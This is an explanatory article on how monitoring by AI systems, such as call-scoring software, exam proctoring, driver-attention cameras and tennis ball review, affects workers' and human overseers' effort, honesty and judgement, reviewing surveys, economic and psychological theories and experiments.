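# How being monitored by AI changes the conduct of workers and human overseers

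## What monitoring by AI is and how its effects are measured

AI monitoring is the observation, scoring or checking of a person's conduct by software that interprets what it records, whether or not a human reads the result. It is part of an older and wider category, electronic performance monitoring, which covers any technical recording and analysis of how employees work. Research on that category goes back to the 1980s and at first dealt mainly with call centres (Kalischko and Riedl, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, 2021). A simple system logs how many calls an agent takes and how long they last. Newer software also processes what the agent said and how. Employers, universities and carmakers have adopted AI monitoring expecting people to work harder, cheat less or pay closer attention when software is checking on them. Studies conflict on whether it also improves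 people's judgement.

Co-op Legal Services is a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates. According to a whistleblower whose account appeared in *The Guardian*, the firm uses a system from OpenAI that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call its call-centre agents handle, gives a percentage score and sends managers pass and fail results. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reported the firm's reply that it reviews all customer conversations to keep standards up and coach staff, and that it has received no formal complaints. One employee, speaking anonymously, said this was different from having someone listen in now and then for compliance, because the software takes in "absolutely every word that you say".

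When a student takes an exam at home, software can analyse their movements through a webcam and flag any that might indicate cheating. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) quotes a student who adapted by keeping still: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

The driver is on a motorway in a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs a person ready to take over. A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's eyes and head, and an alarm sounds if they look away from the road for too long. The car's software therefore checks that the driver is supervising the car.

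### From recording to binding review

These systems differ in how much power they have over the people they monitor. The least powerful only record hours, keystrokes, sound or video. Recording alone counts only as electronic performance monitoring. It becomes AI monitoring when software interprets the record, for instance by flagging the minutes of an exam video in which a second face appears.

Scoring goes further by turning the trace into a grade. An AI system whose grades affect pay or selection is an AI evaluator. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. Constant voice recording applied to 81.3% of the agents, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a conversation. The representatives said that scores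 related to sentiment could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some call centres let agents ask a manager to review a bad score, while at others agents found a review hard to get.

The next form of monitoring is advising, in which the software checks the work while there is still time to change it and proposes a correction that the person may refuse. The alarm in the car does this, as does an AI code reviewer that comments on a programmer's draft.

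The most powerful form is binding review, in which an automated check can overturn a person's decision. In tennis, the umpire still makes the call, but a ball-tracking system can reverse it in front of the crowd.

This ranking orders the forms of monitoring by their power over a decision, and ranking them by their power over a livelihood can give the opposite order. A score that changes a large part of someone's pay may well affect that person more than a reversed line call affects an umpire who keeps the job. Products also combine the forms. Some cars record the driver's gaze, sound a warning, and switch the assistance off if the driver ignores the warning.

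### How common it is

No large survey measures how common AI monitoring specifically is. The closest figures are for algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, as managers used to do. These figures vary greatly depending on how the term is defined.

The highest estimates of how common such monitoring is come from employers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said that their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. But the survey asked about 15 tools, including software that allocates work schedules, so a firm that used only that software would count. Its definition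 also includes tools that collect data on workers without processing it. The OECD attributes the high rates to the breadth of the definition. In the four European countries, 35% of firms used tools that evaluate workers, which are closer to what the Co-op agent faces.

Workers themselves report much lower numbers. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitors their performance. The share was 18% for allocating tasks and 10% for setting working hours. The data come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, based on over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. A worker counts if the program does the task to "a large extent or some extent", according to a note to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*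 (2026). Eurofound's *A new world of work* puts the share for performance monitoring at 35% in finance, compared with 17% for all workers, including the self-employed.

Much of the gap between 79% and 19% arises because the OECD counts firms and Eurofound counts workers. A firm that monitors 50 of its 1,000 workers is one adopter in the OECD's figures, but the other 950 would truthfully tell Eurofound's interviewers that no program monitors them. Some workers may also be monitored by software without knowing it.

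A third survey measures monitoring and algorithmic management separately. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, surveyed 70,316 people in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically monitors the working hours of 37% of EU workers, and cameras monitor the activities of 14%. Algorithms set the schedules of 24% and allocate tasks to 21%. About 9% are subject to both monitoring of their computer activity, calls or messages and automated evaluation, and another 2% are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. These two groups, roughly one EU worker in nine, are in something like the position of the call-centre agent. That is probably the best available estimate of how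 common the relevant kind of monitoring is, although the survey's definition of algorithmic management does not require AI.

In *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) found in a national survey that more than two-thirds of American workers experience some form of digital monitoring and nearly 40% have tasks or schedules assigned by algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *We need better data on workplace AI* cautions that these tools may or may not involve AI.

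### Overseers, and the difference between watching and advising

The driver, unlike the agent and the student, is an overseer, a person responsible for watching an automated system and correcting or stopping it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign the role and train people for it. The overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. This can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, or take weeks, as when a developer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A call-centre manager who reviews a disputed score is also an overseer, though Pannini and Benassi found that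 many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so.

Overseers often receive advice from AI while also being monitored by it, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a radiologist looking for bleeding in a head scan might use a program that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. This is advice because the radiologist receives the information before making a decision. A second program might log the radiologist's diagnoses and flag possible mistakes to a senior colleague, which is monitoring because it gives someone else information about the radiologist.

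Advice carries the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Monitoring creates a different temptation, to choose whatever will be easiest to defend later. Suppose one program both advises and monitors a radiologist, who wrongly accepts its reading. The radiologist may have trusted the program too much, or may have doubted it but not wanted a disagreement on file. The error looks the same in the data either way, but training in scepticism might help a radiologist who is too trusting and do little for one who is avoiding a recorded disagreement. To tell the two causes apart, an experiment has to vary the advice and the record separately.

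### Three comparisons

A claim that monitoring "works" always means that it works better than something else, and studies use three different alternatives.

An employer that has no monitoring needs studies that compare AI monitoring with none. Most older studies make this kind of comparison, but with simpler technology. Kalischko and Riedl tallied the studies of electronic monitoring and job performance that had appeared by 2020. Nine found an improvement, four a decline and seven no effect. The tally counts small and large experiments equally, so it cannot show how big the effect is, but the mixed results make a uniform effect in either direction look unlikely.

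An employer who already has supervisors listening to calls needs to know what happens when software replaces them, which requires comparing an AI observer with a human one. In one of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored and evaluated them. Because no group worked unobserved, the experiment can show which observer leads to better performance, but not whether either is better than no monitoring. Outside the laboratory, replacing a human observer with AI usually changes the amount of monitoring as well. Supervisors in British call centres used to hear a sample of an agent's calls, while the software analyses all of them. If agents then behave differently, the cause may be the switch to AI or just the extra scrutiny.

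Comparing disclosed with undisclosed monitoring isolates the effect of knowing about it. Suppose a company has an AI system write feedback on its agents' calls. The deployment effect is the change in performance caused by what the system does, such as giving better or worse feedback. The disclosure effect is the change caused by telling agents that an AI writes the feedback. A researcher can measure the disclosure effect by keeping the feedback the same and varying what agents are told about its origin, and the deployment effect by doing the reverse. Deployment and disclosure can have opposite effects on performance. If better feedback raised sales by 10% and disclosure lowered them by 6%, a disclosed rollout would show a gain of about 4%, and the company might abandon a good system when the problem was how staff felt about it.

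### Measuring conduct

Researchers measure several aspects of conduct separately. Effort is what a person puts in, such as minutes of active work. Output is what they produce, such as calls completed or ideas listed in five minutes. Accuracy is the share of their decisions that are right. Researchers usually measure honesty by comparing what people report with what they did. They measure willingness to use discretion by how often someone departs from a script or a default when the case calls for it. A call-center agent under a strict scoring system could easily complete more calls but stop departing from the script for a confused, grieving client. A study that counted only calls would show an improvement and miss the loss of discretion.

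Measuring accuracy also requires a source of truth separate from the monitoring system. In tennis, cameras show where the ball landed, but a call centre that scores empathy generally has no such source. If scores rise after the software is introduced, the calls may have improved, or the agents may have learned which phrases raise their scores.

Even with a good source of truth, a single accuracy figure can mislead because it mixes two properties of a judge. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells two cases apart, such as whether a ball landed in or out. The criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before giving one answer rather than the other. An umpire can become more reluctant to call balls out without seeing them any better. The table uses invented figures for 100 close balls, 50 of which landed in and 50 out.

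| | In, called out | Out, called in | Total errors | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 4 | 24 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Review, only the criterion moves | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Review, sensitivity rises too | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2.35 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements. H is the share of out balls that the umpire calls out, and F is the share of in balls that the umpire calls out. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Without review, H is 46/50 and F is 20/50, which gives a d′ of 1.66. The negative c means that this umpire leans towards calling balls out.

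In the second row, total errors fall by a sixth, although the umpire sees practically no better than before. The umpire simply calls fewer balls out, so the number of out balls wrongly called in rises from 4 to 10. Tennis umpires' mistakes shifted in this direction once electronic review could overturn their calls. Only the third row shows better perception, and even there one kind of error becomes more common.

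Whether any of this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the same numbers described head scans, with "out" standing for a bleed, false alarms would drop from 20 to 10 in the second row, and missed bleeds would rise from 4 to 10. If a missed bleed did ten times the harm of a false alarm, the total harm would rise from 60 units to 110. Even the third row, with half the original number of errors, would have a total of 66, slightly worse than no review.

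## What theories of monitoring predict

Economists have mostly studied monitoring as a way to catch people who slack off, while social psychologists have studied it as a way to make people answer for their judgements. Both fields offer reasons to expect that monitoring can make people's work better or worse. Most of the theories are older than AI monitoring, so applying them to it takes further assumptions about how people regard machines.

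### Fear of being caught

Principal-agent theory concerns an employer or other "principal" who pays an "agent" for work that the principal cannot fully see. The theory assumes that the agent dislikes effort and will shirk if nobody is likely to notice. Monitoring makes shirking more likely to be noticed, so the agent works harder to avoid being penalized.

Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, designed a laboratory job simple enough to calculate what a selfish agent who does not mind risk should do. The agent climbed a hidden curve on a screen, and the height reached counted as output. Pay was 100 points unless an audit found output below the target of 75, in which case it dropped to 60, or to 20 if output was also below 40. Anyone could reach 40 for free, but reaching 75 cost 20 points on average. An agent who met the target therefore kept an average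 of 80 points, whether audited or not. One who stopped at 40 could expect 100 − 40m points, where m is the probability of an audit. The two amounts are equal when m is 0.5, so the agent should meet the target at audit rates of 50% or more and stop at 40 at lower rates.

Even in this theory, more monitoring does not always mean more effort. Raising the audit rate from 10% to 40% should change nothing in this job, and neither should raising it from 50% to 100%. Monitoring also needs a penalty, since a selfish agent has no reason to work if nobody acts on the recording. Economists call this agent a "rational cheater", and *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites a call-centre experiment in which many workers behaved like one.

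The theory would be wrong if effort did not respond to the chance of detection or the size of the penalty. Its strictest form is also wrong if people work hard when they cannot be caught, and some do. In Dickinson and Villeval's experiment, about a quarter of agents met the target even when the principal had set the audit rate to zero. That figure comes from only about 50 of 1,820 rounds, because principals rarely chose not to audit.

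### Answering to an audience

While principal-agent theory is about willingness to work, accountability research is about how people think. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give its basic question as "who must answer to whom for what". Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed studies of when accountability weakens a bias in judgement, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They treat thought as an internalised dialogue, in which someone who expects to justify a decision rehearses the conversation beforehand. If people don't know the audience's views, they have to prepare for objections from several sides, and so should think harder and more self-critically.

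In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this on 325 people, who gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised one group confidentiality. They told the others to expect a taped conversation in which they would defend their opinions to another participant, who was either liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and others did so afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity, giving a low score to someone who saw only one side of the death penalty and a higher score to someone who saw several sides and worked out how they were related.

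People who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards it. People who did not know their audience's politics and had not yet taken a stand thought in more complex ways. Those who had already taken a stand mostly looked for reasons why they were right. None of the four issues has an agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show whether more complex thinking led to more accurate judgement.

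Other studies did measure accuracy or bias, with mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability improved people's estimates of probability or made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people keep putting money into failing ventures or let weak evidence distract them. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting of advertising professionals in which accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate.

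AI monitoring often lacks the conditions under which accountability should improve judgement. A call-centre agent who has worked out which phrases the software rewards will find it easiest just to use them. A radiologist whose diagnosis is later flagged by a program has already committed to it and may become defensive. Many systems also have nobody to hear a justification. The theory therefore predicts better judgement mainly where people know in advance that someone will ask for their reasons but cannot guess which answer will please. The case for accountability would be seriously weakened if people in that position made no fewer errors than people who answered to nobody.

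The effect of monitoring also depends on whether people have to answer for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. A car that checks where the driver is looking monitors the process. Tetlock and Mellers warn that this kind of accountability can decay into ritual. A driver, for example, can face the road without thinking about it. Judging people by outcomes avoids the ritual but invites manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers imagine managers of intelligence analysts adding easy forecasting questions to raise their accuracy scores.

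### Effort moves to what is measured

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this can turn a good measure into a bad incentive. In a simple version of their model, a call-centre agent divides attention between the number of calls handled, t₁, and care for each client, t₂. The agent chooses them to maximise

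α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each task and C is the cost of effort, which depends only on the total. If the firm can count calls but cannot measure care, α₁ is positive and α₂ is zero. Every minute spent on care then costs the agent as much as a minute spent on calls and earns nothing, so care collapses. With a fixed wage both rewards are zero, and the agent has no financial reason to neglect either task.

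Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. A fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of output exists. They apply this to paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also cite a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

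AI monitoring could reduce the problem if it measured qualities that firms couldn't measure before, such as the care in an agent's voice. But if agents can raise an empathy score with stock phrases, the score is just another distorted measure. The paper also proposes dividing the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else.

The theory predicts that scores will rise while unscored work gets worse. Steady or better quality in the unscored work would be evidence against the theory. This could happen if the tasks don't compete, for instance when checking a form carefully saves a second call.

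### Distrust

Monitoring may also change how people feel about their employer. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that principals and agents often have a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding based on loyalty, and that agents who have one take tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and work less. Economists call this motivation crowding, because outside pressure displaces the wish to do the job well. Frey expected this effect to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring when the relationship is personal, but not when it is abstract, as in a competitive market.

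Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found that control crowded out motivation in a laboratory game in which a principal could set a minimum level of performance before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a signal of distrust.

Dickinson and Villeval tested Frey's distinction directly with 182 students in Lyon. In half the rounds, the computer paired principals and agents anonymously and changed the pairs each round. In the other half, each pair first spent five minutes asking about each other's siblings, hobbies and favourite music. They then stayed together for ten rounds, sitting side by side and knowing that they could discuss each other's decisions when the session ended. Dickinson and Villeval also varied whether the principal's pay rose with the agent's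 output or was a flat fee. An agent could suspect greed if the principal's pay rose with output, but a principal on a flat fee had nothing to gain from extra work.

The disciplining effect of audits outweighed crowding in both kinds of relationship. Agents met the target more often as the audit rate rose, and the share who produced less than 40 fell from 18% with no audits to 4% with some. Average output was almost the same among strangers (69.5) as in the acquainted pairs (70.1). Crowding occurred only when the pair had met, the principal profited from the agent's output, and the audit rate was higher than a selfish principal would need. The acquainted pairs had only five minutes of small talk, a weak substitute for years of loyalty, so the experiment may understate crowding in real workplaces.

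AI monitoring could belong to either of Frey's categories. Monitoring by software is highly impersonal, which favours discipline. But a manager decided to install the software, and workers who know that manager may see the decision as a sign of distrust. An experiment could test this by keeping the monitoring the same and varying who chose it. If effort fell as much when the software was assigned by lottery as when a familiar manager chose it, distrust would not explain the fall.

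### Loss of autonomy

Monitoring can provoke people even when they have no relationship with the employer for it to betray. Schlund and Zitek start from the idea that people value control over their own actions. When rewards and punishments depend on what an observer sees, people feel they must behave in particular ways. They may try to regain control by criticising the monitoring, refusing to do what it encourages or doing what it forbids. Schlund and Zitek therefore predict that monitored people will feel less autonomous and then resist, possibly by working less.

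The autonomy theory predicts that people's resistance to monitoring should depend on what the monitoring is for. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride towards its owner's daily exercise. Someone who wears the watch for their own benefit can ignore the mistake, but someone whose insurance discount depends on the count can't, and might switch from cycling to exercise that the watch records. The theory would lose support if people resisted just as much when the results were for their own use, or if they performed worse without feeling any less free.

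### Why an AI observer might be different

None of these theories requires the observer to be a machine. Replacing a supervisor with software could still change their predictions in four ways.

Being monitored by software rather than a person probably reduces social-image cost, the discomfort of having other people see you err, cheat or be corrected. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, point out that people are less likely to think a machine is judging their character. That could make them feel less guilty about cheating, and less afraid to try something difficult while being observed. The discomfort returns if other people see what the software finds, as when a stadium screen shows thousands of spectators that the umpire was wrong.

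People also hold beliefs about how machines judge. The students in Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment mostly thought that humans made more mistakes than machines and used more discretion. To a would-be cheat with those beliefs, a lie would seem less likely to be missed or excused by a machine. The same beliefs give honest people a reason to behave stiffly. Schlund and Zitek note that people tend to assume that software ignores context, and that people overestimate how well others can read their intentions. The student who sat like a mannequin during exams did so because she feared the software would misread her.

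Keeping the rules of monitoring secret has less predictable effects. People who know the rules can work out how much they would gain by cheating, and may cheat only a little. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi, they cannot make this calculation when the rules are secret. If any lie might be caught and they don't know how likely that is, they may decide either to tell the truth or to lie as much as possible. Accountability research suggests secrecy could help, because people think harder when they don't know what their audience wants. But they also need a chance to explain themselves, which a secret scoring rule does not give them.

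Finally, software makes it cheap to check everything. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) report that grading all the picture captions in their experiment cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the same job, at a total cost of $6,480. Principal-agent theory predicts that checking everything will end shirking on whatever the software can detect, if penalties are large enough. Crowding and autonomy theories predict the most trouble when everything is checked, because workers then see no sign of trust and are never unobserved.

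### An umpire's threshold

Binding review adds a further possibility, that people change which mistakes they make. The following example is an illustration, with numbers chosen to show the mechanism. An umpire has seen a ball land and believes that it was out with probability p. A wrong "in" call costs the umpire C1 and a wrong "out" call costs C2, where the costs include embarrassment and arguments with players. Calling the ball out has an expected cost of (1 − p)C2, and calling it in has an expected cost of pC1. The umpire should therefore call it out only if

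p > C2/(C1 + C2).

If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50 and the umpire makes the likelier call. If review makes wrong "out" calls more painful and raises their penalty, C2, to 1.37, the threshold becomes 1.37/2.37, or about 0.58. An umpire who is 55% sure that a ball was out would then call it "in" instead of "out", despite having seen the same thing.

The figure of 1.37 comes from Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, who estimated the penalty to tennis umpires when an "out" call is overturned. Using it here assumes that review overturns every mistaken "out" call. If review overturned half of them, the average penalty would be about 1.19 and the threshold 0.54.

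Signal detection theory predicts that the higher threshold will lead an umpire to call fewer good balls out but more out balls in. Take an umpire with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.66 who judges 100 close balls, half of them out. With a threshold of 0.50, the umpire makes about 20 errors, 10 of each kind. At 0.58, the umpire calls about 8 good balls out and 13 out balls in, a total of 21 errors. The umpire in the earlier table made fewer errors after a similar shift because that umpire began with a bias towards calling balls out. This umpire starts with no bias, so any change in the threshold increases the total.

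### Attention and relying on the machine

So far the umpire's concentration has been fixed. In Almog, Gauriot and colleagues' model, umpires also choose how much attention to pay. Attention has a cost proportional to how far it reduces uncertainty about where the ball landed. If κ is the price of attention, the umpire's best strategy satisfies two conditions:

P(in | called in) / P(in | called out) = e^(C2/κ)

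P(out | called out) / P(out | called in) = e^(C1/κ)

The left side of each equation grows as the calls become more reliable. Umpires therefore concentrate harder when errors cost more or attention costs less. (The original model allows κ to differ between balls that land in and balls that land out.)

With κ at 0.5 and half the balls again out, an umpire who faces a penalty of 1 for either kind of error gets 88 of 100 close calls right and makes six errors of each kind. If C2 rises to 1.37, wrong "out" calls fall to about 2.6 per 100 and wrong "in" calls rise to about 6.9, so the total drops from 12 to about 9.5. The total drops because the extra attention prevents more errors than the distorted threshold adds. An umpire who was already concentrating as hard as possible would have the distorted threshold without the extra attention.

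But the umpire may also relax and let the machine fix the errors. Suppose review corrects half of mistakes and the umpire does not mind being overruled. The average penalty for an error is then only 0.5, and the umpire's best strategy is to give calls so little attention that about 27 of 100 are wrong. Review corrects half of those, which leaves more than 13 errors, slightly more than the umpire made without the machine.

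Review makes umpires more attentive if a corrected mistake feels worse to them than an uncorrected one, and less attentive if it feels less bad. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues expect the temptation to relax to be strongest among people who care more about the final outcome than about their own performance. They give the example of drivers who stop watching the road because the car steers itself back into its lane.

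The table sets out what each theory predicts when software begins to check all of a person's work.

| Theory | Expected change in conduct | Where the change should be largest | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent | More effort, less cheating | Detection was unlikely before, and penalties are real | Effort does not respond to the risk of detection |
| Accountability | More careful judgement, or conformity if people know what the observer wants | People must give reasons and have not yet committed themselves | No fewer errors when people answer to an audience of unknown views |
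| Multitask incentives | Better scores, worse unscored work | Pay depends on the score, and tasks compete for time | Unscored work holds up or improves |
| Motivation crowding | Less effort | Workers know and trust whoever imposed the monitoring | The same fall when nobody chose to monitor them |
| Loss of autonomy | Criticism, resistance and possibly less work | The software evaluates people and seems blind to context | The same resistance when the results are for people's own use |
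| Costly errors and attention | A shift towards the less painful error, with more attention if being overruled hurts and less if it does not | Binding review, with one error more embarrassing than the other | The mix of errors and the level of attention stay the same when those costs change |

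## Laboratory and online experiments comparing AI with human observers

An experimenter can keep the amount of monitoring the same and change only whether people believe a human or an AI is watching. Researchers have used this method to study effort, quality of work, honesty and how applicants describe themselves. Most of their experiments compared an AI observer with a human one but did not include an unmonitored condition.

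### Ideas under a critical observer

In an experiment by Schlund and Zitek, students came up with ideas for a theme park while monitored by either a research assistant or a supposed AI, which was actually a Zoom account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". Students first worked in groups to list themes for the park. After three minutes, the assistant or the account sent every group a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to list attractions for one part of the park. Students who believed that an AI was monitoring them listed 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a research assistant, a gap of about half a standard deviation. In comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the human group.

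The groups differed in more than whether a person or an AI observed them. The research assistant left the video call, came back and spoke the message aloud, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek also did not preregister the experiment by publishing their predictions and planned analysis beforehand, so there was more room for chance findings.

A preregistered repeat with 117 participants addressed both problems by making each observer a Zoom account without video that stayed for the whole task and sent the message in writing. The gap shrank but remained, with 6.2 ideas in the AI group and 7.7 in the human group. A gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the observer made no difference (p = 0.021). Students in the same group could have influenced one another, which would make the evidence weaker than the number of students suggests.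 For the first experiment, at least, a reanalysis with mixed models, which can allow for such grouping, gave the same pattern.

The autonomy theory predicted this result but does not explain it well. In the repeat experiment, the AI group did feel less autonomous, scoring 3.9 on a seven-point scale against 4.6 for the human group, and people who felt less autonomous complained more about the monitoring. But felt autonomy did not predict how many ideas a person had, and controlling for it reduced the gap between the groups only from 1.56 ideas to 1.51. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may instead have found the AI cold, or had trouble concentrating while it monitored them.

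The message could also be to blame, because it was the same however well a group was doing. Some groups must therefore have received criticism they did not deserve. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research in which people quickly lost trust in algorithms after an error but were more forgiving when a human made the same error. If that happened here, the experiments measured how people react to unfair criticism from a machine, and a system that judged their work accurately might do less harm.

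Studies of real AI feedback have had mixed results, so fair or friendly feedback may help but cannot be relied on to do so. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, De Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) used trained models to evaluate people's ideas as they produced them, and found that the feedback improved creativity. They ran a preregistered experiment with 554 people and a second, larger study. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), however, cites experiments by Spiliotopoulou and colleagues in which even positive AI feedback could reduce effort and intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake.

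How an employer uses the results of monitoring seems to matter more than who collects them. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Depending on the group, either an algorithm or a person analysed the calls, either to evaluate performance or to give feedback to help the worker improve.

When the monitoring was for evaluation, people expected to feel less autonomous under the algorithm (2.5 out of 7) than under a person (2.9). They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.07). When the monitoring was for development, neither difference was statistically significant, and both favoured the algorithm. Switching the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development raised felt autonomy by 0.7 points and lowered the intention to quit by 0.9. Replacing the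 algorithm with a person, while still monitoring for evaluation, raised autonomy by only 0.4 and lowered the intention to quit by only 0.3.

These are predictions about an imaginary job. Schlund and Zitek warn that a real company could face a backlash if it describes monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. In their remaining study, 107 people recalled one occasion when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI (2.8 versus 3.3) and a stronger desire to resist it. But the two occasions may have differed in many other ways, such as how much was at stake.

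### Captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* used a real AI evaluator. Almog and colleagues recruited 208 Americans in November 2024 through Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. Each participant wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. About half learned that ChatGPT would grade the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, while the others learned that a graduate student would. Neither group knew that the other existed.

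Workers received $8 plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Because the bonus depended on rank, a generous grader made it no easier to get. If it had depended on reaching a fixed grade, workers might have tried less hard for whichever grader they thought more generous, and that could have explained any difference.

Workers wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for a human, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on them, 85 seconds against 94. The time saving came from pasting text, which workers did in 20.1% of captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those for a human. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it. When Almog and colleagues analyzed pasted and typed captions separately, the difference in time between captions for ChatGPT and those for a human disappeared, but the difference in length remained.

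The paper concludes that caption quality fell. At a given length, captions written for ChatGPT scored between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether ChatGPT or graduate students did the grading. But who the captions were written for also affected their length, which makes a comparison at equal length hard to interpret. Without the adjustment for length, the average grades point in opposite directions.

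| Who graded the captions (maximum 9) | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT | Actual difference | Difference expected from length | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 | −0.27 | +0.11 | −0.38 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 | +0.10 | +0.22 | −0.12 |

The last two columns are rough calculations. Almog and colleagues estimate that an extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point when the graduate students graded it and 0.5 when ChatGPT did. The extra 22 characters should therefore have added about 0.22 and 0.11 points, respectively.

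The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to the captions people wrote for ChatGPT. Adjusting for length turns this small gain into a loss because the captions improved by less than their extra length would predict, so some of the added text was padding. The adjusted result is evidence about how people write for an AI, but it does not mean that the captions were worse.

Adjusting for length also means comparing different kinds of people. Suppose conscientious workers write longer and better captions, and everyone adds 22 characters when writing for ChatGPT. A 251-character caption would then typically come from an average worker in the ChatGPT group but from an unusually conscientious one in the human group. At equal length, the human group would look better even if writing for ChatGPT made nobody less careful.

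ChatGPT's grades are better evidence of a decline, since they fell without any adjustment. But the tests on the unadjusted grades seem to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, although each worker wrote 20 of them, which makes chance differences look more certain than they are. The estimates adjusted for length do account for captions sharing a writer. The graduate students' preference for the ChatGPT group came from two of the three graders, and it disappeared once Almog and colleagues looked at pasted and typed captions separately. Writing for ChatGPT clearly made captions longer and pasting more common, but whether it made captions worse depends on the grader.

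Workers also seem to have misjudged what their graders wanted. The graduate students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did, yet people kept captions short for them. Almog and colleagues suspect that people expected humans to prefer concise writing. People who knew that ChatGPT would grade them could have tailored their captions to it, but it gave them lower grades than it gave people writing for someone else.

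The increase in pasting is easier to explain. Workers may have expected a human to look down on captions written by a chatbot. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people assessing applications for a charity penalised cover letters that seemed to be written by ChatGPT. Pasting is only a rough sign of outside help, because people can paste their own notes or retype a chatbot's answer.

Asking workers directly gave much lower figures. Only 13 of the 208 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues then offered $1 to anyone who correctly guessed whether detection software would attribute any of their captions to ChatGPT, and 29 people predicted it would. Of the 26 workers who had pasted text into at least 18 captions, only half predicted this.

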